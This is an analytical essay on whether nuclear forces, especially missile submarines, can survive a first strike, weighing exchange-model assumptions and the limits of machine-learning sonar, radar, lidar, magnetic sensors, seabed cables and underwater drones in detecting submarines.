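Calculations that assume forces are on peacetime alert favour the attacker. Wirtz doubts that this assumption fits any situation in which a government would want to attack. In quiet times, a president may have the opportunity to attack but has no reason to. In a crisis, there may be a reason, but both sides will be sending submarines to sea and launchers into the field. Modest steps that do not look threatening, such as moving a few launchers, can make a large difference to survivability.

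China's practice of storing warheads apart from its missiles makes this less reassuring. Glaser and Fetter describe how crews would have to move the warheads by guarded road or rail convoy to the garrisons or to launchers in the field. Those convoys probably look distinctive from above. An attacker that recognised them could strike the storage sites, or the tunnels and bridges along the way, before the launchers were armed. China could avoid this by moving the warheads early, but that might signal that it expected a nuclear war. The most dangerous moment for such a force may therefore come after a crisis has begun but before the force has finished dispersing. An analyst who models only peacetime and full alert will miss that period.

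With enough tactical warning, meaning evidence that an attack is already under way, the defender can move its leaders to safety, get its bombers into the air, and launch its silo-based missiles before they are hit, a policy called launch on warning. For example, an attacker might have a 59 per cent chance of destroying the defender's whole arsenal if no missiles are launched on warning. If there is an even chance that the defender launches its silo-based missiles in time, the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation falls to about 30 per cent. Leaving out launch on warning, as Lieber and Press did in their later calculation about silos, makes the attacker's prospects look better than they are.

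Attackers can shorten warning time by sending warheads on lower trajectories. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that fly part of an orbit before coming down, calculates that warheads on low trajectories could reach the United States from Russia in under 20 minutes, compared with about 30 on a normal path.

An attacker must hit everything at nearly the same moment, which favours the defender. If an attacker is in contact with each of five submarines 90 per cent of the time, it is in contact with all five 59 per cent of the time, assuming it loses contact with each one independently. At 50 per cent each, it is in contact with all five only 3 per cent of the time, or about 11 days a year. An attacker free to choose the date could wait for one of those days, but an attacker in the middle of a crisis may not be able to wait.

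An attacker also has to maintain contact with a target until the weapons arrive, so Horowitz and colleagues stress that machine learning would have to deliver results in real time. Lieber and Press's 2006 scenario allowed American bombers to fly several sorties. According to Wirtz, this could have stretched the attack over several days and given the Russians time to organise some retaliation.

### Command systems and missile defence

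*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* lists survivable command among the requirements of deterrence, along with procedures for assessing an attack and ordering a response. If the defender's communications can fail, a count of surviving weapons understates the attacker's chances. Lieber and Press's 2006 model favoured Russia in this respect because it left Russian command posts off the target list.

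Command failures are also likely to affect many launchers at once. In the hypothetical force above, orders failed to reach 20 per cent of the surviving launchers, and the table treated each failure as independent. With 20 launchers in the field, the attacker had a 1 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that no launcher receives orders, the attacker's chance of escaping rises to about 20 per cent, and adding launchers would hardly reduce it.

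Glaser and Fetter describe three ways to protect against this, all with drawbacks. A country can make its leaders and their communications harder to destroy, as the United States did during the Cold War with an elaborate and expensive system of sensors and mobile command posts. It can authorise commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact, which makes an unauthorised launch more likely. Or it can prepare to launch on warning, which risks acting on a false alarm. Analysts usually cannot tell from public evidence how well these measures would work, because governments hide their command arrangements even more carefully than their missiles.

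Missile defence helps the attacker most when only a few warheads survive. If each of the 50 launchers above has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, there is an 8 per cent chance that none survive and a 54 per cent chance that no more than two do. A defence that could reliably stop two warheads would raise the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation from 8 to 54 per cent. Such a defence would be much less useful against submarines, because a single Chinese Jin-class boat carries 12 missiles. If one boat survived and fired its full load, the defence would have to stop at least 12 warheads.

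The effect on the target state's confidence may be as important. According to a Union of Concerned Scientists (2009) summary of their paper, Li and Nie argue that American interceptors, combined with the likely results of a massive first strike, could make Chinese leaders doubt their ability to retaliate. Interceptors that seem inadequate against a full arsenal may seem highly effective against the missiles that survive a first strike.

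But interceptors can also fail for a shared reason. If each has an even chance of hitting a warhead and the misses are independent, firing four gives a 94 per cent chance of stopping it. If all four hit or miss together, because a decoy that diverts one diverts them all, the chance stays at 50 per cent. An analyst who multiplies miss rates from separate tests may therefore greatly overestimate the attacker's defence.

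### A defender who does not adapt

Exchange models usually describe both forces on a single day. This favours the attacker if the defender would respond to a growing threat before the attack. Lieber and Press accept that many defenders could do so, but the attacker also improves its forces over time. In 2016 they thought their earlier work had understated the improvement in American counterforce weapons.

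An estimate can go out of date quickly when an arsenal grows. When Glaser and Fetter estimated that the United States had a 55 to 95 per cent chance of destroying every Chinese silo-based missile, China had about 20. By January 2026 it had 343 silos, although some may be empty. At the same odds per silo, the United States would have a 3 to 74 per cent chance of destroying every missile if about 120 silos hold one, and a chance of between almost zero and about 41 per cent if all 343 do.

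Such an attack would also need far more warheads, because the attacker has to hit every silo unless it can tell which are empty. Glaser and Fetter assigned 40 Minuteman missiles to 20 silos. At two warheads per silo, attacking 343 silos would take 686 warheads, nearly 40 per cent of those the United States has deployed.

Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that American advances could put strong pressure on China to enlarge its nuclear force or adopt launch on warning, and China has since moved towards both. The think tank Defense Priorities interprets the build-up as an effort to secure China's second strike so that the United States cannot coerce it, particularly over Taiwan. China could see American accuracy and missile defences improving and had years to respond, but it might not get such warning of new detection software.

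## Whether machine learning can hear quiet submarines

Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound, which can travel tens to thousands of kilometres under water. Light and radar waves penetrate the sea only a few centimetres to 100 metres, according to *Climate Change and Military Power*, a study of submarine hunting in a warming ocean.

Active sonar usually detects a modern submarine from farther away than passive sonar does, because the hunter controls how loud the pulse is. But the submarine can hear the pulse before the hunter hears the echo, so a navy that wants to follow missile submarines secretly in peacetime has to rely mostly on passive sonar and on software that can pick out very faint noise.

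### The passive sonar equation

Engineers use the passive sonar equation to predict whether a hunter will detect a submarine. Its terms are in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 10 more decibels means ten times the power and 3 more means about twice. In the version that *Climate Change and Military Power* gives, the sonar detects the submarine if

SL − TL − NL + AG + PG ≥ DT

The source level (SL) is how much sound the submarine radiates, which only the submarine's owner can change. By open-source estimates, which may be inaccurate, Soviet nuclear submarines of the 1970s radiated 150 to 170 decibels. More recent figures are 110 to 120 decibels for Chinese nuclear submarines, about 110 for Russian ones and about 95 for American ones.

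Transmission loss (TL) is how much the sound weakens on its way to the microphone. The sound spreads out, and seawater absorbs and scatters some of it. In deep water, sound often curves downwards and returns to the surface in rings called convergence zones, and a microphone between two rings may pick up nothing. Software can help a navy predict where the sound will go and place its microphones there, but it cannot make the sea carry sound better.

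The noise level (NL) includes sound from waves, rain, animals, ships and the hunter's own machinery. Although machine learning cannot reduce the noise in the sea, a program can learn what a passing freighter sounds like and filter out some of that sound.

Array gain (AG) is the benefit of combining several microphones to listen in one direction. If the noise at each microphone is independent, n microphones provide a gain of 10 log₁₀ n decibels, so 32 microphones provide about 15 decibels. Better software may combine the signals more effectively, but a large improvement requires more microphones or a longer array.

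Processing gain (PG) is how much filtering the sound and averaging it over time raise the signal relative to the noise. The detection threshold (DT) is how far the signal must then stand out before the system reports a target. Lowering the threshold reduces missed submarines but increases false alarms. Machine learning can help most with these two terms. For example, a program might learn that several faint machinery tones rise and fall together, which would let it report weaker targets without more false alarms.

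For a known signal in steady random noise, statisticians have known since the 1930s which test misses the fewest targets at a given rate of false alarms, and no AI system can beat it. Machine learning can improve detection only where older methods fall short of the best possible performance, as they do when the noise is irregular or nobody knows exactly what the submarine sounds like. Listening for longer also helps, but a detector that simply averages sound energy needs 16 times as long to pick up a signal 6 decibels fainter, and by then the submarine may have moved away.

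### What six decibels would be worth

Suppose, for illustration, that better software adds 6 decibels of processing gain. The sonar can then detect a signal with a quarter of the power it needed before. When sound spreads in all directions, doubling the distance cuts its power to a quarter, so the detection range doubles and the area covered quadruples. When a layer of water traps the sound and it spreads only sideways, doubling the distance halves its power, so the range quadruples and the area grows 16-fold.

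The table applies the equation to submarines of different loudness, with sound spreading in all directions. It assumes a noise level of 60 decibels, an array gain of 20, a processing gain of 15 and a threshold of 5. These round numbers are illustrative. With them, a 110-decibel submarine is detectable at 10 kilometres, the range Stefanick used in his search example. The calculation ignores absorption and the ocean's layers, so the longest ranges are especially rough.

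| Submarine | Source level | Detection range | Range with 6 decibels more gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear, 1970s | 150 dB | 1,000 km | 2,000 km |
| Chinese nuclear | 115 dB | 18 km | 35 km |
| Russian nuclear, 2010s | 110 dB | 10 km | 20 km |
| American nuclear, 2010s | 95 dB | 1.8 km | 3.5 km |
| Quietest diesel-electric | 70 dB | 100 m | 200 m |

The differences between submarines are much larger than the improvement from the software. Even with the extra 6 decibels, a hunter would have to come within 3.5 kilometres of the American submarine, closer than it needs to be to detect the Russian one with the old software.

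Making the submarine 6 decibels quieter cancels the gain exactly, but this may take years, because refitting or replacing a submarine is much slower than updating software. *Climate Change and Military Power* also reports a general view that designers have already used most of the main ways to quieten submarines, though countries behind the United States can still catch up. Meanwhile, a crew can quieten its submarine by slowing down.

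A disarming strike would need a gain of far more than 6 decibels. In Stefanick's example, searching a bastion within a week would require a detection range of about 260 kilometres instead of 10. That would take a gain of about 14 decibels if a layer traps the sound and about 28 if it spreads in all directions. In the second case, the software would have to detect a signal nearly 700 times weaker than before.

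A small gain could still matter at a choke point. Noise and transmission loss fluctuate, so the equation gives a probability of detection, which *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025) calculates as the chance that the signal exceeds the threshold. Under some conditions, a gain of a few decibels raises that probability from 50 to 90 per cent. If a navy already has microphones across a strait that submarines must use, new software could make an unreliable barrier fairly good.

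### Why Sanchez expects only gradual gains

Sanchez, a researcher at MIT, made rough estimates of what each technology could do and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. According to *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, the abstract of a talk on the work, quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection. Satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. AI addresses a current problem, separating a faint signal from noise.

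Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary because algorithms in the unclassified literature have shown only modest improvements. From this and his other findings, he concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. The evidence on AI comes from algorithms already published, so it is strong for the next few years but weaker for the coming decades. The sonar equation is a better reason to expect limits because it will also constrain future software.

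Other specialists disagree about how much room for improvement is left. *Climate Change and Military Power* argues that there is practically none at long range, because the best submarines are so quiet and the sea is getting noisier. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, sees more potential. He said in Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* that very good sensors have long existed and the difficulty has been sorting the signal from the noise, which machine learning can make much simpler. In the same article, Clark said that submarine hunters had already been using AI algorithms for about a decade. If so, today's sonar performance already includes some of the gain.

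### What programs can recognise

Published research mostly tests whether a program can recognise a ship's type from its sound. The programs are highly accurate on ships included in their training data, but less accurate on ships that were not.

In *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (2026), Soti, Sone and colleagues trained a small neural network on ShipsEar, a Spanish collection of about three hours of recordings. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed ships and wrong labels, but they could not rule out that clips from the same recording were in both the training and test sets. When they used DeepShip, a Canadian collection of 47 hours, and kept each recording in only one set, the score fell to 0.72. A network about 71 times larger did no better in validation. They also tried to reproduce a published result of 95 per cent accuracy, but their program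 reached 99 per cent on the recordings it had trained on and 62 per cent on the others.

Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, measured how much this kind of overlap matters. They collected 2,460 hours of sound from 4,218 ships that had passed within two kilometres of microphones off Canada's west coast, and kept each ship out of the test set if it was in the training set. Their best program classified recordings as one of four ship types or background noise with 66 per cent accuracy. With the usual random split, the same program scored 83 per cent. On two older collections, careful splitting lowered accuracy by 10 to 48 percentage points.

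Collecting more data improves accuracy slowly. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships recorded raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one. If that trend continued, raising accuracy from 66 to 90 per cent by adding ships alone would take more than nine doublings, or over 500 times as many ships. No navy could record that many missile submarines, because Russia has only 13 and China six.

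The small number of targets also helps the hunter. A navy could use a program that had memorised the sound of every Chinese missile submarine, even if it recognised no others, as long as it could still identify each of them on another day and at another speed.

Two studies come close to testing this with merchant ships. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang 2026) tested a program on different voyages by the same 50 ships it had been trained on. The program named the right ship 53 per cent of the time, where random guessing would get 2 per cent, and had the right ship among its top five guesses nearly 70 per cent of the time. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (Tyagi 2026) set a harder task. The program had to match a recording of a ship to an earlier passage by the same ship, using 40 ships it had never trained on. It put the right ship first 25 per cent of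 the time, while an automated version of the traditional method, which compares machinery tones, scored 26 per cent. Combining the two raised this to 35 per cent. Tyagi concludes that such programs can give a human analyst a useful shortlist but cannot identify a ship on their own.

These results suggest that an archive of recordings of particular submarines would be useful. The United States probably has one, since *Climate Change and Military Power* quotes a claim that its navy could identify individual Soviet submarines by hull number. Public benchmarks may therefore understate how well the best-equipped navies can recognise submarines.

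Programs also lose some accuracy in unfamiliar waters. Cao and colleagues added recordings from their own much larger collection to DeepShip's training set. Recordings from the same microphones as the test set raised one program's accuracy from 65.6 to 68.2 per cent, while those from other microphones raised it only to 66.0. This fits Stefanick's argument that machine learning favours a defender with fixed microphones in home waters, but the evidence is weak because accuracy varied by more than that between runs.

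### Recognising a ship and detecting a submarine

None of these tests shows that a program can detect a quiet submarine. In the Canadian collections, the ships were usually within two kilometres and were broadcasting their identity by radio, which is how the researchers knew what they were hearing. If a cargo ship radiates 180 decibels, an illustrative figure, its sound is ten million times as powerful as that of a 110-decibel submarine. The program is also given recordings that contain a ship to classify, or at most has to tell ships from background noise. A submarine hunter has to listen to long stretches of sea that are nearly always empty, where even a low rate of false alarms can produce many false contacts.

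*From Signals to Evidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that feeds two minutes of sound from a ring of 32 microphones into a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The model outputs whether a target is present and, if so, its direction, its distance and the tones it is making, along with a confidence level. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the system on signals ranging from as powerful as the noise to one-thousandth as powerful (30 decibels below it), and they report reliable detection.

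Ordinary processing can already recover a steady tone from that much noise, so this result is less remarkable than it sounds. Suppose a tenth of the target's power is in one tone, which puts the tone 40 decibels below the noise. If the noise is spread evenly over the system's 1,000-hertz band, a filter half a hertz wide blocks all but one part in 2,000 of it, a gain of 33 decibels. Combining the 32 microphones could add as much as 15 decibels more, which would put the tone as much as 8 decibels above the remaining noise.

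The targets were also simulated. Li and colleagues placed them 3 to 25 kilometres away in water with a constant sound speed, one at a time and always at the same depth as the microphones. The training and test sets used the same grid of positions. Some of the background noise was real, but the researchers adjusted each target's loudness to give the signal level they wanted. The experiment therefore tests how well the system handles faint signals, but not how far away the system would detect a submarine of a given loudness.

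An attacker also has to identify what it detects. According to Finabel (2026), a European military research centre, passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones.

### The shortage of recordings and the 2026 exercise

The most obvious obstacle to better detection software is the lack of recordings to train it on. ONCship contains 4,521 hours of underwater sound, but only about 11 of those hours are labelled "military", and they come from ships that were broadcasting their identity, which submerged submarines do not do. Chinese articles have claimed that an AI-based detection system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. According to Asia Times, Kaushal and his colleague Edward Black reply that this would take several layers of connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on what the targets sound like.

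Lockheed Martin, an American arms company, is trying to reduce the problem by retraining its software during a mission. In July 2026 the US Navy tested the company's SensorMAX system off Hawaii, during the multinational Rim of the Pacific exercise. Naval Today's *US Navy trials Lockheed Martin's AI-powered sub hunter* (2026) reports that two helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating microphones that radio back the sound they pick up. SensorMAX monitored the sound and helped the crews identify targets. When the crews identified a new target, operators on the ground labelled its sound, retrained the software and sent a small update to the helicopter. Lockheed Martin says that each round of retraining takes less than five minutes.

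A fast update is useful once a navy has found a submarine. If one helicopter records a new boat, others can soon listen for the same sound. But somebody still has to detect the boat and label the recording correctly, and a wrong label would spread just as fast. The test therefore shows how quickly a navy can share a discovery, but it provides little evidence of how faint a submarine the navy can detect.

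The system also saves labour. *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026) reports that a crew can monitor eight sonobuoys at once, which the company says is twice as many as before. If the buoys' coverage doesn't overlap, doubling their number doubles the area covered. Where sound spreads in all directions, a 3-decibel improvement in every buoy would also double the area. Much of AI's near-term benefit may come from letting the same number of people monitor more buoys, even if each buoy's detection range stays the same.

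These figures come from the manufacturer, and neither article gives a detection range, a false-alarm rate or the type of submarine the helicopters were hunting. A navy in an exercise also knows there is something to find. The test is good evidence that the US Navy is close to using this kind of software, but it doesn't show that missile submarines on patrol are easier to hear.

### A noisier and warmer ocean

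Rising noise from shipping could offset some of the gains from better software. Ships produce low-frequency noise in the same range as submarines, and *Climate Change and Military Power* predicts that shipping noise will increase over the next 50 to 80 years. In the sonar equation, each extra decibel of noise cancels one decibel of processing gain. Software might remove some of this noise, because a navy can often see where the ships are and learn what they sound like, but this would be harder with many ships at once, because their sounds merge into a general rumble.

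Warming changes how sound bends. The study simulated a 100-hertz tone from a submarine in average conditions for 1970–1999 and for 2070–2099. For the later period it used a high-emissions scenario, the worst case in the climate models. It then calculated the greatest distance at which a passive sonar could detect the submarine, assuming the sonar could tolerate 80 decibels of transmission loss.

| Area | Submarine's depth | Range in 1970–1999 | Range in 2070–2099 |
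|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | 100 m | about 10 km | almost 100 km |
| Atlantic, beyond the Bay of Biscay | 200 m | 60 km | under 20 km |
| Greenland Sea | 300 m | 60 km | just over 20 km |
| Philippine Sea | various | about 10 km | about 7 km |
| Sea of Japan | 100 m | 10 km | about 45 km |

In most of these cases detection becomes harder. If sound in the Greenland Sea spread in all directions, a 6-decibel gain would bring the range back from 20 to about 40 kilometres, still well short of 60. The exceptions are submarines near the surface in two of the areas. A submarine in the Atlantic could avoid this by staying deeper, except when it had to come up to communicate. North Korea's noisy submarines would be less able to do so because they cannot dive very deep. The simulations found no significant change in the South China Sea, so warming would give China's submarines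 there little extra protection.

These changes take most of a century, and the study held ocean noise and sonar technology constant, so its results are of little use for predicting the balance in the 2030s. Sonar software could improve many times before the water warms that much. But the recordings used to train it would gradually match the sea less well, and navies would have to keep collecting new ones.

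## Whether satellites, magnetic sensors and underwater drones can track submarines

Quieter machinery hides a submarine only from passive sonar. The hull still pushes water aside, blocks light and disturbs the earth's magnetic field. American and Soviet researchers began looking for ways to detect these effects after the first nuclear submarine entered service in 1954. Sanchez judged that modern versions of these methods do not improve detection, but the reasons differ by sensor, as does how much AI could help.

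### Radar images of the surface

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so radar satellites must look for a submarine's effects on the surface. A moving submarine slightly raises the water above it (the Bernoulli hump) and leaves a V-shaped pattern of waves behind it (the Kelvin wake). Lisman (2019), in *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection*, a primer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the hump above an Ohio-class submarine at 1.6 centimetres when the boat is 100 metres down and moving at 10 metres a second. The hump's height grows roughly with the square of the speed, so at 2.5 metres a second, a more plausible patrol speed, it would be about 1 millimetre, which Lisman says radar satellites cannot detect.

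The Kelvin wake fades even faster. Its strength at the surface is proportional to e^(−gd/v²), where d is the submarine's depth, v its speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. For the same boat at 10 metres a second, depth reduces the waves to about one part in 18,000. At half that speed the waves effectively vanish, so a crew can defeat this kind of search by slowing down.

A submarine might still leave internal waves, which travel along the boundary between warm and cold layers of water and can alter the surface above. *Detection of Ship Wakes in SAR Imagery Using Cauchy Regularisation* (2020) lists these among four kinds of wake in radar images, but excludes them from its tests because they occur in shallow water and are less common. It searches noisy radar images for the other three, which appear as straight bright or dark lines.

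Machine learning is well suited to finding the faint lines that wakes leave in radar images, but it needs examples. In *On the Modelling of Ship Wakes in S-Band SAR Images*, Kamirul, Pappas and colleagues (2024) simulated radar images of wakes and trained a program to classify surface ships from them. Accuracy improved notably when they mixed simulated images with real ones. A navy with few pictures of submarine wakes could try this too. However, the program would learn only the effects included in the simulation, and the standard formulas predict almost no wake for a slow, deep submarine.

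### Laser sounding

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse. Blue-green light travels farthest in seawater, so an aircraft can use it to map what lies below. A submarine shows up either as a reflection that returns earlier than expected or, if the hull absorbs the light, as a hole in the map. Lisman reports that a US Navy system has reached 200 metres and that some people expect a Chinese project called Guanlan to reach 500. *Climate Change and Military Power* puts the limit for light at only about 100 metres.

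The 500-metre projection looks doubtful because seawater removes a fixed share of the light with every metre. Suppose the water is clear enough that a pulse loses only half its strength every 20 metres. About a millionth of the light would return from a depth of 200 metres, even before counting what the hull fails to reflect. Detecting a submarine at 500 metres would require a system about a billion times more sensitive than one that works at 200 metres. In the same water, software that could recognise a signal 100 times weaker would add only about 66 metres of depth. Cloud and murky water reduce the range further.

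A laser can also measure the height of the sea surface. NASA's ICESat-2 satellite measures the height of land ice to within 2.5 centimetres, which is too coarse to detect a 1-millimetre hump above a submarine, even on a sea without waves.

Glowing plankton can sometimes reveal a submarine. In 1918 the German submarine *U-34* passed through glowing plankton in the Strait of Gibraltar, and Allied forces spotted and sank it. The US Navy and Soviet scientists later tried to detect such glows with instruments, but had trouble telling submarines from whales and shoals of fish. Lisman found no open American funding for the work as of 2014.

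### Magnetic and quantum sensors

A submarine's steel hull becomes slightly magnetic in the earth's magnetic field, and aircraft have used this effect to hunt submarines since the Second World War. A quantum magnetometer measures the field through its effect on atoms, electrons or superconducting circuits. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare* (Coy, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at MIT, estimates how far away such a sensor could detect a Columbia-class missile submarine. Coy notes that quantum magnetometers are already in service. One is the MAD-XR, which the Canadian company CAE makes for the US Navy's submarine-hunting helicopters. CAE says it can detect disturbances within 1,200 metres.

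The submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to one-eighth. With Coy's estimate of the hull's magnetism, the greatest detection range in metres is about 585 / ∛B, where B is the smallest change the sensor can detect, in nanotesla (the earth's own field is around 50,000 nanotesla). A sensor ten times as sensitive therefore has only slightly more than twice the range.

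The table applies this formula. The last column divides a bastion of three million square kilometres, Stefanick's round figure, by the area each sensor covers. This ignores overlap between sensors, so the true number needed would be higher.

| Smallest detectable change | What it represents | Greatest range | Sensors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nT | roughly what CAE's claimed range implies | 1.3 km | 600,000 |
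| 0.01 nT | noise left after filtering in one airborne study | 2.7 km | 130,000 |
| 0.0001 nT | fields that hospital brain scanners measure | 13 km | 6,000 |
| 0.000001 nT | noise of a good superconducting sensor | 58 km | 280 |

Coy treats about 10 kilometres, a rounding of the third row, as the maximum range for the near future. But the thesis also lists superconducting sensors with a hundredth of that row's noise, and the same formula gives them the range in the last row, so the sensors themselves don't limit the range to 10 kilometres. The main obstacle is background magnetic noise from solar activity, shipwrecks, rocks and the aircraft itself. If 0.01 nanotesla of it remains after filtering, the range stays below 3 kilometres however good the sensor is.

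AI could therefore help magnetic sensors more than radar or lasers. A program could learn how the noise in one place varies and subtract it. It could also compare several sensors, since a distant solar disturbance affects them all about equally and a nearby submarine does not. Coy leaves machine learning to future work but thinks it might increase detection range more than better sensors would. If it reduced the remaining noise a hundredfold, the range would rise from 2.7 to nearly 13 kilometres, but nobody has published a result like that for a submarine.

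Coy also says that making the ocean transparent would take about a million floating detectors, each with a range of 10 kilometres. Together they would cover some 314 million square kilometres, close to the area of all the world's oceans. A single bastion would need about 10,000, which would be a large but not absurd programme. But the bastion's owner would notice the detectors and could remove them.

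The cube law also limits how much a submarine gains by masking its magnetism. Lisman reports that electromagnets inside a hull can mask 99 per cent of its magnetism, but this would cut the detection range only by a factor of 4.6. Crews can also reduce the signal by choosing a heading across the earth's magnetic field, and navies already demagnetise hulls in port.

In April 2025, Chinese researchers published tests of a drone-carried magnetometer. According to National Security Journal's *Is the Stealth Submarine Era Over?*, the researchers say it is as sensitive as the MAD-XR and far cheaper. If they are right, the advance is in price rather than range. Horowitz points out that China would still need a huge number of these sensors, even in the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea.

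### Seabed cables

Fibre-optic cables can detect sound in the sea without microphones. Equipment on shore sends laser pulses down the fibre, and tiny flaws in the glass scatter some of the light back. Sound in the water stretches and squeezes the cable very slightly, which changes the timing of the returning light. One cable can thus act as thousands of sensors. Xenaki, Gerstoft and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed acoustic sensing for ocean applications*, explain that researchers have mostly used the technique for low-pitched sounds such as whale calls and ship noise. A straight cable responds mainly to stretching along its length, so it detects sound better from some directions than from others. Its sensitivity also depends on how deeply it is buried and what the seabed is made of.

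The best published test is by Ramirez-Torres, Macias-Guarasa and colleagues (2025), in *Vessel Detection and Localization Using Distributed Acoustic Sensing*. They used a 28-kilometre cable off Zeebrugge in Belgium for ten days in June 2023, when 745 ships reported their positions in the area. The cable had 2,774 sensing points, each measured 3,125 times a second, which produced nearly nine million readings a second. No human team could monitor that much data, so the method depends on machine learning. The programs scored over 90 per cent at detecting ships within a kilometre, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Their estimates of a ship's distance were off by 141 metres on average.

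Ships are much louder than submarines, though. If a cable could detect a 180-decibel cargo ship 30 kilometres away, it would detect a 110-decibel submarine at only about 10 metres, assuming sound spreads in all directions. Perfectly combining the signals from all 2,774 points along the cable could raise that to about 500 metres. Ordinary microphones would do far better, and a navy that wanted a reliable barrier would probably still lay microphones. Cables could be a cheap supplement in straits they already cross. Ramirez-Torres and colleagues say most commercial equipment covers a few tens of kilometres of cable, though newer methods reach well beyond 100. The middle of an ocean cable would therefore usually be out of reach.

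### Combining weak reports

People who expect submarines to become easier to detect rarely base that on one sensor. Rose Gottemoeller, a former NATO deputy secretary general quoted in National Security Journal, thinks stealth "will be difficult to sustain" as sensors of every kind spread. Finding submarines would then depend largely on whether data fusion can separate a few real contacts from many false ones.

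Suppose a navy searches for one submarine in a bastion by dividing the area into 100,000 cells, each about 5.5 kilometres across. Its sensor detects the submarine 95 per cent of the time when it scans the right cell, and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of empty cells. One sweep of the area would then produce about 100 false contacts and probably the real one, so each contact would have about a 1 per cent chance of being the submarine.

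Suppose the navy now checks every contact with a second sensor of the same quality. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it rejects nearly all the false contacts, and a contact that both sensors report is real about 90 per cent of the time. The chance of detecting the submarine falls from 95 to 90 per cent, because both sensors have to detect it.

But an eddy might fool both sensors by changing the surface pattern and how sound travels underwater. The table shows what happens if some things that fool the first sensor always fool the second.

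| Share of false contacts that fool both sensors | Chance that a contact reported by both is real |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |

Even a 1 per cent overlap halves the navy's confidence. Looking again with the same sensors removes errors caused by something brief, such as a passing whale, but not those caused by an eddy that lasts for weeks.

The most useful pairs of sensors therefore measure unrelated things. Pairing an acoustic sensor with a magnetic one, for example, helps rule out whales, which are not magnetic, and shipwrecks, which are silent. A merchant ship triggers almost every sensor, but a navy can usually see it and rule it out. An attack submarine guarding the bastion is harder to distinguish from a missile submarine, because both are steel, make noise and are hidden.

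AI could improve these odds by learning what causes false contacts. For instance, a program that can predict where eddies will form can discount the reports they produce, but it needs detailed knowledge of the local sea. In *Statement for the Record*, written for a congressional commission on China, Erickson (2026) reports that Chinese naval experts believe their oceanography lags well behind America's. If they are right, this kind of software would be less effective outside China's home waters.

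The sensors also have to cover the same place at nearly the same time. A satellite might produce an initial list of 100 contacts, but a magnetometer has to pass within a few kilometres of each one. If ten aircraft each check one contact an hour, checking them all takes about ten hours. A submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be 100 kilometres away by then.

### From a contact to a track

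A navy that has found a missile submarine must keep track of it until the order to attack, which may never come. Over that time, a small chance of losing contact each hour grows into a large one. Suppose a pursuer has a 99 per cent chance of keeping contact through each hour and cannot find the boat again once it has lost it. Its chance of still having contact is 79 per cent after a day and 18 per cent after a week. Coy notes that a tracking system that loses a submarine needs new information before it can start again.

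Underwater drones are the usual proposal for this job. Horowitz gives the speeds and ranges of three large drones. The last column shows how long each would take to cover its full range at the listed speed.

| Drone | Length | Speed | Range | Time to cover the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese extra-large prototypes | 40 m | 37 km/h (claimed) | 18,500 km | 21 days |
| American Orca | 26 m | 15 km/h | 12,000 km | 33 days |
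| Australian Ghost Shark | 12 m | 13 km/h | 1,600 km | 5 days |

Missile submarines can travel at up to 20 knots, or 37 kilometres an hour, according to Coy. At that speed, a submarine would be 22 kilometres ahead of an Orca after one hour. Only the Chinese prototypes are supposed to be fast enough to keep up, and they probably couldn't do so for 21 days, because the energy needed to travel a kilometre rises roughly with the square of speed. If their range applies at 10 kilometres an hour, for example, matching the submarine's top speed would cut it to about 1,350 kilometres, or a day and a half of travel.

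A submarine becomes much louder when it sprints, so a drone that forces one to speed up might help other hunters find it, even after the drone loses contact. Missile submarines normally patrol slowly, so a drone that could hear one could follow it most of the time without using much energy. The drone's sensors are therefore at least as much of an obstacle as its batteries. A small vehicle has room for only a short row of microphones, and even much larger arrays may barely detect the submarine it is following.

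The drone also has to report what it finds. Graham and Singer describe the options for doing so, all of them poor in contested waters. Light signals need clear water and exact aim, mobile phone networks reach only a short way offshore, and sound is unreliable in cluttered, shallow water. Chinese engineers are working on buoys that receive a drone's signals through the water and relay them by satellite. They are also developing seabed docks where drones could recharge without surfacing, and sensors that stay dormant for months until a sound signal activates them.

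Docks would ease the endurance problem that Stefanick cited as an argument against drones, but only near the docks. A country could install them in its own coastal waters and perhaps in a few straits, but covering the open Pacific would take a very large number of them.

### China's "Transparent Ocean"

The buoys and docks belong to a Chinese plan called Transparent Ocean, the most ambitious of the current programmes. Graham and Singer describe its five layers. Satellites, including the Guanlan system with its radar and lidar, would scan wide areas and direct the other sensors where to look. Buoys and unmanned vessels on the surface would relay messages, and gliders and drones would patrol the water below. Cables would connect listening posts on the seabed. The fifth layer, software called the "Deep Blue Brain", would combine the data and pass targets to weapons.

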